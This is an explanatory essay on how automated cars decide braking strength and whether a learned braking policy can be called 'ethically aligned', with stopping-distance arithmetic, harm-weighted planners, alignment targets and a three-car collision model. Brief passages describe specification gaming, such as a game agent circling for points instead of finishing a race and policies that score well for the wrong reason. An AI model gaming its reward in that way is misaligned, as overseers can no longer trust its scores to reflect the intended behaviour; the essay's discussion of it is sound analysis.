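# Whether a learned driving policy can be called ethically aligned, and how braking trade-offs are judged

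## How an automated car decides how hard to brake

In an automated car, software does some or all of the driving. Automated cars range from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has done too little or nothing, to driverless taxis. In all of these cars, software turns sensor readings into a brake command, and the strength of that command can change who gets hurt in a crash and how badly.

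Automatic emergency braking and driverless taxis, the two ends of the range, are both in everyday use in late 2026. By 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles in the United States had some form of automatic emergency braking, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing that the company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or roughly 51,000 a day. Other cars fall between the two ends, driving themselves almost everywhere while a human watches.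 Tesla moved its version to a single neural network (a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts by training) in 2024, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes several other manufacturers' plans to sell similar systems from 2026.

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a neural network to brake the middle car of three in a line so that it limits the harm to all three. They added a formula-based backup and called the result "ethically aligned". Judging that description requires knowing roughly how an automated car turns sensor readings into braking.

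### From sensor to brake

For example, a car may be travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, with another car close behind, when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical design, in which separate programs run in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software identifies the pedestrian and the car behind and estimates the position and speed of each. Prediction software forecasts a range of possible movements for each over the next several seconds, since the pedestrian may stop, carry on or jump back. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats a moment later on fresh data, so braking is a series of small decisions, and the car can ease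 off if the pedestrian retreats.

The planner controls braking by choosing a deceleration, the rate at which the vehicle loses speed, in metres per second squared (m/s²). Tyre grip limits the deceleration, and *A Simple Formula Allows Calculation of Distance* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022) puts the maximum at around 7 to 10 m/s², depending on the car and its tyres.

The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts:

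stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration, which the formula treats as constant. The first term is the reaction distance and the second the braking distance. Because the second term depends on the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The University of Idaho teaches a version that replaces a with gravity multiplied by the sum of tyre friction and road slope, so the formula gives a longer stopping distance on a slippery or downhill road.

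For a human driver, t averages about 1.5 seconds, according to the research review in *Stopping distances*, a guide by the road-safety charity Brake. The British Highway Code uses 0.67 seconds, for an alert driver. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the average driver covers 21 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking. The total of 35 metres matches the dry-road figure in the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*. The average driver would hit the pedestrian at about 42 km/h.

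Suppose the automated car needs only half a second to start braking. It covers 7 metres in that time, and if it then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops about 4 metres short of the pedestrian. At a gentler 4 m/s², the braking distance grows from 14 to 24 metres, and the car reaches the pedestrian at 25 km/h.

### Why the hardest braking is not always the best

Harder braking is better for the pedestrian but can put the people in the car behind at greater risk. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, braking at 7 m/s² shrinks the gap between them by almost 8 metres before that driver touches the pedal, compared with 4.5 metres at 4 m/s². Harder braking also tends to raise the closing speed, which is the difference in speed between two vehicles when they collide.

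Rear-end crashes and pedestrian crashes both do serious harm. For 2019, NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. That year, motor-vehicle crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians and injured 76,000 more. Crashes involving pedestrians thus killed more than three times as many pedestrians as the number of people killed in rear-end crashes, but rear-end crashes injured more than seven times as many people. Only some of those rear-end crashes result from hard braking, so the figures cannot settle how a car should brake. They show that the answer may depend on how deaths are weighed against injuries.

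Hard braking can also harm the people inside the vehicle. A belted passenger can usually take full braking without harm, but an unbelted one slides forward, and a passenger standing in an automated shuttle may fall even without a collision. Comfort also favors gentler braking in ordinary driving, since people dislike sharp braking and dislike sudden changes in braking even more.

An automated car may also detect a hazard that isn't there. Some sensors, for example, have mistaken the steel plates that cover roadworks for obstacles. NHTSA is concerned that hard braking for no reason could cause rear-end crashes, so its rule includes two false-alarm tests, one with a steel plate and one in which the car drives between two stationary vehicles. In both tests, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation,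 wanted the limit set at zero, but the agency answered that so little extra braking was unlikely to cause a crash and that smaller amounts were hard to measure.

### Planners with a written cost formula

A policy is the rule that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does next. A crude policy would be "Brake at 7 m/s² whenever a person is within 25 metres." Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the car trades one person's safety against another's.

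Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner of the hand-written sort. It generates many candidate trajectories, meaning paths with speeds attached, and estimates what each would mean for every road user nearby. Two quantities do most of the work:

- Harm is a number standing for how badly a crash hurts someone. On this planner's scale, 0 is a collision that injures nobody and 1 is the worst possible injury.
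- Risk is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. A 10 percent chance of a harm of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of a harm of 0.9 make a risk of 0.059.

In practice, the planner simplifies the risk calculation by using the highest product of probability and harm along each trajectory instead of adding the products up, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. It then scores each trajectory on risk, discomfort and lost progress, and sends the acceptable trajectory with the lowest score to the controls.

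Such a cost function multiplies each party's harm by a harm weight before adding the harms. Suppose hard braking leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.01 and the driver behind with 0.04, while gentle braking leaves them with 0.05 and 0.01. With equal weights, the totals are 0.05 for hard braking and 0.06 for gentle braking, so the car brakes hard. Doubling the weight on the driver behind changes the totals to 0.09 and 0.07, so the car brakes gently. The weights therefore affect the distribution of harm, meaning how much of the total each party bears, even when the situation on the road is the same.

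This trade-off is explicit, so anyone with access to the code (Geisslinger and colleagues published theirs) can find the weight, argue about it and change it. The planner uses a neural network to forecast where other people will move, but it makes the trade-off with a formula that someone wrote.

### Networks with no written formula on board

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an end-to-end system as one in which training shapes the whole mapping from inputs, such as camera images, to outputs, such as a trajectory or a throttle setting, with the final driving behaviour as its goal. Many of these systems still have recognisable internal stages for perception and prediction, and some have separate safety filters, so they are not sharply separate from the classical design. The policy is still learned, though, and nobody wrote out by hand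 how the car should weigh the pedestrian against the car behind.

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two most prominent training methods, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded human driving, so if the drivers braked early for children near the kerb, the network will tend to do so too. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. A simulated car brakes repeatedly, and the algorithm adjusts the network towards whatever scored well. The reward function is the formula that gives the score, and a simple one might subtract 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each jolt. Guan and colleagues find that imitation learning is more common in end-to-end driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe using imitation learning first, to get a competent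 driver, and then reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

If a driving policy learns only by imitation, its trade-off between the pedestrian and the following vehicle is never made explicit. The trade-off comes from the habits of the recorded drivers, and Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that imitation tends to carry over human biases along with human skill.

Reinforcement learning is a mixed case, because engineers write an explicit reward function but use it only in training. Wang and colleagues' function has a penalty that grows with the square of the closing speed in a collision, a penalty for getting too close too fast, a penalty for abrupt changes in braking, and a bonus for finishing without a crash. Three adjustable weights balance the penalties. The car itself runs a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, that takes in the positions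 and speeds of the three vehicles and outputs an acceleration. None of the network's weights can be labelled "the driver behind". An outsider can learn what the engineers were aiming at by reading the reward function, but can find out how the network brakes only by testing it.

### Where value judgements enter

Both designs require choices about how much each person's safety counts. These choices are built into the harm formula, the weights, the constraints, the training data, the alarm threshold and the fallback rule.

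The choice of harm formula affects which outcome counts as worse. Wang and colleagues calculate harm from the two vehicles' masses and the square of their closing speed. With equal masses, two collisions at 5 m/s therefore count as less harmful than one at 8 m/s (50 against 64, before the mass factor). A formula proportional to speed would reverse the order. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate the probability of serious injury with an S-shaped curve fitted to US crash records. The curve flattens at high speed, so once serious injury is nearly certain, a faster crash counts as hardly any worse. They fit separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and deliberately leave out age and gender. Designers must also choose whose harm to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can switch between minimising the risk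 to the automated car and minimising the risk that other road users face.

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their ethical principles equally in their demonstration. They left open what the weights should be and said that a social consensus among road users should set them.

A constraint is a limit that a policy may not cross for any gain, whereas a cost can be outweighed. Constraints can be physical, like the maximum deceleration in Wang and colleagues' model, or moral. For example, NHTSA's pedestrian tests allow no contact at all, because the agency judged that no impact with a pedestrian is slow enough to be tolerable under any circumstances. A cost-based test might have accepted a light touch. Geisslinger and colleagues' "maximum acceptable risk" is between a constraint and a cost, since their planner may exceed it when every available trajectory does.

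Choosing training data involves judgements that are harder to see. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an imitation stage that starts from a selection of good human driving, and somebody has to decide which driving is good. If they choose mostly smooth rides, the data will contain few emergency stops.

The alarm threshold is the probability of a collision at which the car starts to brake hard. A lower threshold makes the car brake for more pedestrians who are about to step out, but also for more shadows and steel plates. This mostly benefits people in front of the car, while the harm from the extra false alarms falls mostly on the people inside it and behind it.

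The last part is the fallback rule, which applies when the normal method fails or looks unreliable. When no trajectory passes its checks, the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone. In Wang and colleagues' method, the car predicts the total harm from the network's braking and from the best constant deceleration, which a separate set of equations supplies, and uses whichever option has the lower total. This guards against a badly trained network, but because it compares only total harm, it would accept a manoeuvre that spared two of the cars at the expense of the third if the total were lower.

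## What it means to call a driving policy ethically aligned

Wang and colleagues call their own braking policy "ethically aligned" and a car that simply brakes as hard as it can "non-ethical". They consider a policy more ethical if it results in less total harm across the three vehicles, though the driver who is harmed most might not accept that definition.

A policy can only be aligned with something, such as its designers' instructions, its users' preferences, public opinion, the law or a moral theory. A policy that fits one of these may violate another. The description can also claim more or less. From weakest to strongest, it can mean:

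- conformity: the car's behaviour fits a stated standard;
- justification: the behaviour fits a stated standard, and the designers can justify that standard to the people it affects;
- responsiveness to reasons: the policy itself picks out moral reasons and acts on them.

Showing that a driving policy conforms to its harm weights takes different evidence from showing that those weights are acceptable. A crash simulation can support a claim of conformity, but it gives a pedestrian no reason to accept the weights.

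### What the policy could be aligned with

A philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six targets that people tend to run together. Applied to braking, they are:

- Instructions: the car does what its designers literally told it to do. If they told it never to hit the vehicle ahead, it could obey by braking at full strength in front of a lorry.
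- Expressed intentions: the car does what the designers meant, including what they forgot to write down.
- Revealed preferences: the car does what people's behaviour shows they prefer, for example by copying how they brake.
- Informed preferences: the car does what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts.
- Interests: the car does what is objectively good for people, such as keeping them uninjured.
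- Values: the car does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Literal instructions are a poor target because a trained system can satisfy them without doing what its designers intended. Gabriel mentions CoastRunners, a racing game in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Revealed preferences are especially hard to use for braking because people reveal them only in situations they actually meet, and few drivers have ever had to choose between a pedestrian in front and a car behind. Even where recordings of such choices exist, many different reward functions would explain the same behaviour. A driver who braked gently may have been thinking of the car behind, trying not to spill a drink, or just slow to react.

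Informed preferences correct mistakes but not selfishness, since a passenger who knows all the facts may still prefer that somebody else gets hurt. Interests come closer, but the pedestrian and the driver behind both have an interest in staying unhurt, so the car still needs a way to choose between them. Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning principles that can cover rights and justice as well as welfare. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, add that most technical discussion focuses on the case of one person and one machine. A braking emergency usually involves several people, most of whom did not choose the car.

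The values a driving policy should follow could come from public opinion, law or moral theory. Public opinion can be mistaken, and Gabriel denies that learning from people's existing choices is enough to make a machine ethical. Wright's *Rightful Machines* takes a Kantian approach in which self-driving cars should meet a public standard of justice rather than one group's ethical preferences.

The training method may favour some moral theories over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a score, and act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that creates the most happiness, so the two fit together easily. Rights are harder to build in, because a right is a claim that a larger benefit to other people does not override. The most promising technique, according to Gabriel, requires engineers to specify every constraint in advance, and the trained system tends to respect them only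 approximately. An engineer who trains a car to minimise total harm may have picked a moral theory because it suited the algorithm.

Some newer work no longer treats preferences as the target of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that a system should meet the norms appropriate to its role. The paper discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons of its outputs. It argues that these people are usually applying a standard such as harmlessness, not reporting what they would like for themselves. An automated car has the role of a driver, so on this view it should meet the norms of good driving, which include consideration for people outside the car.

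*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows why the choice of target matters in practice. It describes a driving policy with this reward function:

R_total = α × R_base + β × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

R_base covers basic safety, R_learned comes from a model of human annotators' preferences, and R_explicit contains written ethical terms, including a 100-point penalty intended to stop the car from ever deliberately using pedestrians as obstacles. Their default weights are α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and λ = 0 respectively, so the annotators' preferences dominate and the written ethical terms contribute nothing. The safety term is described as a set of hard constraints, but it enters the sum as a weighted cost, so a high enough preference score could in principle outweigh it. The learned reward is some evidence about norms if the annotators judged what a good driver ought to do, but if they only picked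 the outcome they liked, the car is aligned with their tastes.

### Conformity to a stated standard

Wang and colleagues use "ethically aligned" to mean conforming to a standard, in their case total harm. Many researchers on normative multi-agent systems, a field that studies how rules and norms shape the behaviour of interacting programs, also mean conformity to a standard. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that these researchers typically stipulate that a set of norms is moral, then call an agent's behaviour moral to the extent that it complies.

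Conforming machines occupy the two lowest levels of the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An "ethical impact agent" is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and so is every car. An "implicit ethical agent" has ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into its design, like the device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. A car with automatic emergency braking is also an implicit ethical agent, as is a network that engineers trained with a penalty for harm, and neither has to represent anything as right or wrong.

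To prove conformity, designers have to state the standard before they test the policy, precisely enough for someone else to check. "Minimises total harm, with equal weights, for three cars travelling at 50 to 80 km/h" meets this requirement, but "brakes ethically" is too vague. The claim that the policy minimises harm is false if a different way of braking would have caused less harm in even one emergency within the stated range. That counterexample would not refute the more modest claim that the policy causes less harm on average than full braking, but this claim compares the policy with only one alternative.

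Knoks and Slavkovik separate evaluative categories, such as good and bad, from deontic ones, such as right and wrong. Goodness comes in degrees and depends on the alternatives, whereas rightness does neither. A policy that cuts total harm by a fifth is better than its predecessor in that respect, but the size of the reduction doesn't determine whether it is right to put the remaining harm on one particular car.

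The main weakness of conformity as a criterion is that a policy can meet it by following any standard, even a bad one. Moor notes that machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus configures a computer to send spam. A car could conform perfectly to a standard that counts only injuries to its own passengers, though few pedestrians would accept that standard.

### Why good average behaviour is not enough

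A low average harm does not show that a policy even conforms to the standard, because rare severe harms can have little effect on the average. Suppose that in 10,000 emergencies, policy A causes a harm of 50 ten times and a harm of 1 the rest of the time, while policy B always causes a harm of 1.1. Policy A has the lower average, at 1.049. But if the standard also says that nobody may suffer a harm above 10, only policy A violates it, in ten emergencies.

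Testing may not reveal such cases. If a policy gets through 3,000 independent simulated emergencies without a serious failure, the tester can conclude with about 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would average four serious failures a month if each car faced one such emergency a month.

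That calculation assumes that roads produce the same mix of emergencies as the simulator. Knoks and Slavkovik list two weaknesses of training with human feedback: the agent's moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments, and the agent can offer no justification beyond having maximised its reward. For example, a policy trained on dry roads may brake gently at first to protect the car behind and leave the hard braking for later, which fails on ice because the tyres have too little grip to brake hard.

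A policy can also score well for the wrong reason. In a simulator where the car behind always brakes promptly, the policy may learn to depend on that, and its score will stay high until it meets a distracted driver. Sometimes the score leaves out the ethical behavior being judged. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes a toy driving simulation in which badly injured cats, standing in for people such as crash victims, lie in some of the lanes. The ordinary reward function was deliberately incomplete. The experiment compared a learner trained on that function with one that received extra ethical guidance. It found no significant difference during training in total reward or number of collisions, so no one could have told from those two figures alone which learner had the guidance.

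Total harm can also hide how that harm is distributed. Wang and colleagues found that two training algorithms with the same reward function could produce policies that differed in which car they gave more room.

### Justifying the standard to the people it affects

A passenger who dislikes the weights a robotaxi company gives to different harms can take another taxi, but a pedestrian or the driver behind the taxi cannot opt out. The agreement between the company and its customers therefore cannot justify the weights to them.

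The justification reading is close to Gabriel's view. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who found the true theory could not count on persuading everyone else with evidence and argument, and would end up imposing it on them.

He considers three ways to look for fair principles. The first is to find a principle that people already share for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate. Most people accept that everyone deserves some protection from physical violence, but that does not settle how a car should divide a risk it cannot avoid. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be the passenger,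 the pedestrian or the driver behind has no motive to favour any one of them. The third is to combine individual views by voting or adding up preferences, but it is mathematically impossible to build a consistent collective ranking from individual rankings without violating some mild condition of reasonableness.

Geisslinger and colleagues similarly leave the weights in their planner to a social consensus among road users. Wright's public standard of justice is comparable, although it rests on a theory of law rather than a poll.

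Designers who claim their standard is justified should publish it, give reasons that address each affected group, and show that those groups had some part in choosing it. The hardest person to satisfy is the one who does worst under the standard. "You were as likely as anyone to benefit" may satisfy a driver who is sometimes in front and sometimes behind, but it is less convincing to someone who never travels by car. Gabriel adds that a real consensus has to be stable, so people should still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. A survey majority is weaker evidence, because a majority can favour putting the risk on a minority.

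The claim that a driving policy is ethically aligned fails if an affected group has a reasonable objection that the designers cannot answer. It also fails if people agree only on the wording. Gabriel discusses an analysis of 84 AI ethics documents, the largest share of which came from companies and private industry. The analysis found convergence on five principles, including fairness and the avoidance of harm, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. People who would set the harm weights quite differently could easily agree on "minimise harm" in the same way.

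### Responding to moral reasons

A person can do the right thing without responding to the reasons for it. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is as useful as any other, but the donor made it for the wrong reason.

The next level in Moor's classification is the "explicit ethical agent", which can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Such a machine acts on ethical considerations rather than merely in accordance with them. Above it is the "full ethical agent", such as a normal adult human, which also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor wants researchers to aim for explicit agents. He doubts they would need consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it. He would test their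 competence mainly by asking them to justify their decisions, because humans disagree about ethics too often for their answers to serve as the standard.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed a reinforcement-learning agent along these lines. Their agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into a person on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and people in the water drown unless the agent pulls them out. The design works in four steps:

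1. The agent receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning".
2. Each fact triggers a rule. A person on the bridge is a reason to wait, and a drowning person is a reason to rescue.
3. If the agent cannot follow both rules, the one with the higher priority wins. In the example, rescue has priority over waiting.
4. A filter, which they call a moral shield, blocks every action that does not fit the winning rule. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions.

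A braking version might contain the rules "pedestrian ahead, so brake hard" and "car close behind, so brake gently", with priority for the pedestrian. Unlike a large harm weight, this priority cannot be outweighed by enough harm on the other side. The rules are also easy to correct. In Baum and colleagues' design, a "moral judge", who can be a human, tells the agent what it should have done and why, and the agent updates its rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise states that an observer who can see a similar agent's reasoning can directly correct a missing reason or a wrong priority.

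Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that really exist support it. If a car's sensors miss the vehicle behind it, braking may be fully justified internally and still be the wrong thing to do. In the 2024 paper, they present the formal design and leave its evaluation to later work. The design relies on people for much of the moral perception, since the agent starts with labels for the relevant facts and a table of which actions count as waiting or rescuing.

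Pairs of nearly identical emergencies could help test whether a policy responds to reasons. Its braking should change if the car behind is closer, but not if the pedestrian's coat is a different colour. A policy that fails such tests is not responding to the right reasons. Passing them is weaker evidence that it is, because a network can learn the right pattern without having anything that deserves to be called a reason. The network of Wang and colleagues receives no information about people, so nothing in its input could serve as a moral reason.

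### The argument about acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015) that it matters a great deal whether a machine can act for reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons and hoped to find objections that would not count equally against driverless cars.

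The philosopher John Danaher's blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) describes an argument that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because that would require someone to reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, which nobody can do. Danaher replies that machine learning may get round the problem, because a machine can infer principles from sample cases without anyone writing them down. Learned braking policies are developed in roughly this way. That does not give them moral judgement, but it means that the lack of a complete list of principles is not enough to rule it out.

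The other argument applies even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, restate it, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Anyone who decides whom to kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
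3. Machines do not have such states and will not have them soon.
4. A machine therefore cannot act for the right reasons, even when it picks the target that those reasons support.
5. There is therefore a moral objection to letting it decide.

The 2015 paper compares the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations, such as a large reduction in mistakes, could outweigh their objection.

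A braking car affects who is at risk of dying, although it does not select people to kill as a weapon does. Anyone who thinks that every life-and-death decision must be made for the right reasons therefore has to include some braking decisions.

One reply, which Skerker and colleagues concede, is that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that such a machine is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. The point applies easily to driving, where human motives include anger and showing off. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects the objection as unsound.

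Another reply is that only designers and operators need reasons. A guard rail doesn't need to understand why it should stop a car from going over a cliff, as long as the engineers understood and the road authority put it in the right place. Amitai and Oren Etzioni hold a similar view in an article whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that cars have no moral agency, that the word "autonomous" misleads people on this point, and that ordinary human ethical choices can deal with much of the problem.

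This reply works for a hand-written planner, because its designers can point to the weight that produced a decision and explain why they chose it. With a learned policy, the designers can give reasons for the reward function, the training scenarios and the decision to put the car on the road. But if the network brakes in a way they neither intended nor tested, they have no reason to offer for that act. The reply therefore shows that the car itself need not respond to reasons, but only to the extent that its designers know how the policy behaves. Who is to blame after a crash is a separate question.

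### What *Ethically Aligned Design* asks for

Engineers have used the phrase "ethically aligned" since at least 2016, when the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, published a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. A full edition followed in 2019. In the title, the phrase describes the work of designing a system, not a finished control policy.

The 2019 edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Under effectiveness, developers must provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. Under transparency, people must always be able to find out the basis of a particular decision. Competence concerns the knowledge and skill operators need. The document also recommends that designers identify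 the norms of the community in which a system will operate, which is close to the position of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

None of the eight principles sets a harm weight or requires a car to minimise total harm. A simulation in which a braking policy lowers total harm provides some evidence of effectiveness and perhaps of well-being, but almost none on the other principles. A network that outsiders can understand only by testing it also does poorly on transparency. The document is therefore closest to the justification reading, though it also requires evidence.

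### Requirements for a braking policy

The first five requirements below are necessary for conformity, and all seven are necessary for justification. The car does not need moral reasons of its own to meet them, because the people who build and operate it can supply the reasons if they know how it behaves.

1. The developer states the standard before testing, including whose harm counts, with what weights, and which constraints no gain may override.
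2. The developer states which situations the claim covers and what the car does outside them.
3. The tests include rare and unfamiliar emergencies, and the results show the worst cases as well as the average.
4. The results give the harm to each party separately as well as the total.
5. The braking changes with facts that matter, such as the gap to the car behind, and does not change with facts that don't.
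6. People outside the company can find out why the car braked as it did in a particular case.
7. The developer gives every affected group, including people outside the car, reasons to accept the standard and some part in choosing it.

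## Calculating harm when three cars brake in a line

A developer who reports the harm to each party as well as the total needs a way to calculate both. *Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) provides one for a very simple case, in which three automated cars drive in a line and the middle one decides how hard to brake. Its decision can move harm from one car to another. Wang and colleagues later built their learned controller on this model.

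### The model

Car 1 is at the front, car 2 in the middle and car 3 at the back. An obstacle appears, and car 1 brakes as hard as it can. Vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which cars share speed, position and braking data by radio, alerts the other two, and each starts to brake after a short delay. Car 3 also brakes as hard as it can. Car 2 can brake at any constant deceleration up to its maximum. If it brakes too gently, it hits car 1, and if it brakes too hard, car 3 hits it.

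When car 2 runs into car 1, the harm to each is:

H1 = m2 / (m1 + m2) × Δv

H2 = m1 / (m1 + m2) × Δv

Here m1 and m2 are the masses of the two cars and Δv is the closing speed, so harm is measured in metres per second. The lighter car suffers more harm. If a two-tonne car hits a one-tonne car at a closing speed of 6 m/s, the harm is 4 m/s to the lighter car and 2 m/s to the heavier one.

The formula is based on crash research that found a strong correlation between a person's chance of injury and the sudden change in their car's speed. To get from harm to that speed change, one multiplies by (1 + e), where e is the coefficient of restitution. This is the speed at which the cars separate divided by the speed at which they met. It is 0 if they stay together and 1 if they bounce apart with no loss of energy, and in rear-end crashes it is typically between 0 and 0.3. If the speeds just before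 impact are v1 and v2, the speeds just after it are:

u1 = v1 + (1 + e) × H1

u2 = v2 − (1 + e) × H2

The model needs these speeds because one crash can cause another. For each deceleration that car 2 might choose, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find which neighbouring pair collides first, and at what closing speed.
2. Calculate the harm to both cars.
3. Give both cars their new speeds and let them carry on braking.
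4. Check whether the other pair now collides, and if so add that harm.

The last step is a weighted sum, H = W1H1 + W2H2 + W3H3, in which each W is a harm weight. With every weight at 1, H is the total harm. With two of the weights at zero, it is the harm to a single car. Sidorenko and colleagues say that the ethical principles for choosing the weights are outside the scope of their paper. In Halmstad University's interview *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars*, Sidorenko gives the number of passengers in each car as an example of what might matter, and mentions two possible goals, minimising the overall harm and redistributing it fairly.

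The model assumes that no car swerves, that every collision is exactly in line, and that each neighbouring pair can collide only once. The obstacle explains why car 1 brakes, but the model includes no pedestrian and does not count harm to anyone in the road.

### When car 2 can avoid every crash

In the paper's first example, cars 1 and 3 are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and car 2 at 18 m/s. There are 12 metres between cars 1 and 2 and 10 metres between cars 2 and 3. Car 2 starts braking 0.5 seconds after car 1, and car 3 starts 0.8 seconds after car 1. Cars 1 and 3 brake at 6 m/s², and car 2 can brake at up to 7 m/s².

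Stopping distances are enough to find the safe range:

- To miss car 1, car 2 must brake hard enough. Car 1 stops after 33.33 metres, so car 2 has 12 + 33.33 = 45.33 metres. It covers 9 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 36.33. Stopping from 18 m/s in that distance takes 18² / (2 × 36.33) = 4.46 m/s².
- To leave room for car 3, car 2 must not brake too hard. Car 3 covers 16 metres before braking and 33.33 while braking, or 49.33 in all. It starts 10 metres back, so car 2 has to travel at least 39.33 metres, of which 30.33 are under braking. The limit is 18² / (2 × 30.33) = 5.34 m/s².

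If car 2 brakes at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s², no cars collide. If it brakes at its maximum of 7 m/s², it stops well short of car 1, but car 3 hits car 2 at about 5.7 m/s (21 km/h). The gentler braking is preferable however the harms are weighted, because every car does at least as well.

Sidorenko and colleagues conclude that cars must communicate to drive ethically, but this example doesn't quite show that. A car that sensed only what was ahead, and braked no harder than it needed to stop behind car 1, would decelerate at 4.46 m/s² and avoid a collision with car 3 as well. It would do this without a message from car 3, though with no margin for error. The case for communication is stronger when the gaps between cars are shorter.

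### When a crash is unavoidable

The second example changes only the gaps, which shrink to 5 metres in front of car 2 and 7 metres behind it. Car 2 must now brake at 5.5 m/s² or more to stop behind car 1, but at no more than about 4.9 m/s² to stay clear of car 3, so no braking rate prevents both collisions.

According to the paper, car 3 avoids a collision if car 2 brakes at less than 4.14 m/s². Between 4.14 and 6.62 m/s², car 2 collides with both of the other cars. Car 2 always collides with at least one of them. The paper also states that car 1 avoids a collision if car 2 brakes at less than 6.62 m/s², but this should be more than 6.62 m/s², because harder braking keeps car 2 further from car 1. The paper's account of the order of the collisions supports this correction.

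The paper does not give the cars' masses, so the figures below are a separate calculation, not the paper's results. They assume equal masses, a coefficient of restitution of 0.3, and equally hard braking before and after an impact.

| Deceleration of car 2 (m/s²) | What happens | Harm to car 1 | Harm to car 2 | Harm to car 3 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Car 2 hits car 1 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0 | 4.69 |
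| 5.52 | Car 3 hits car 2, which then hits car 1 | 2.05 | 3.50 | 1.45 | 7.00 |
| 6.6 | Car 3 hits car 2 | 0 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 7.0 | Car 3 hits car 2 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 5.19 |

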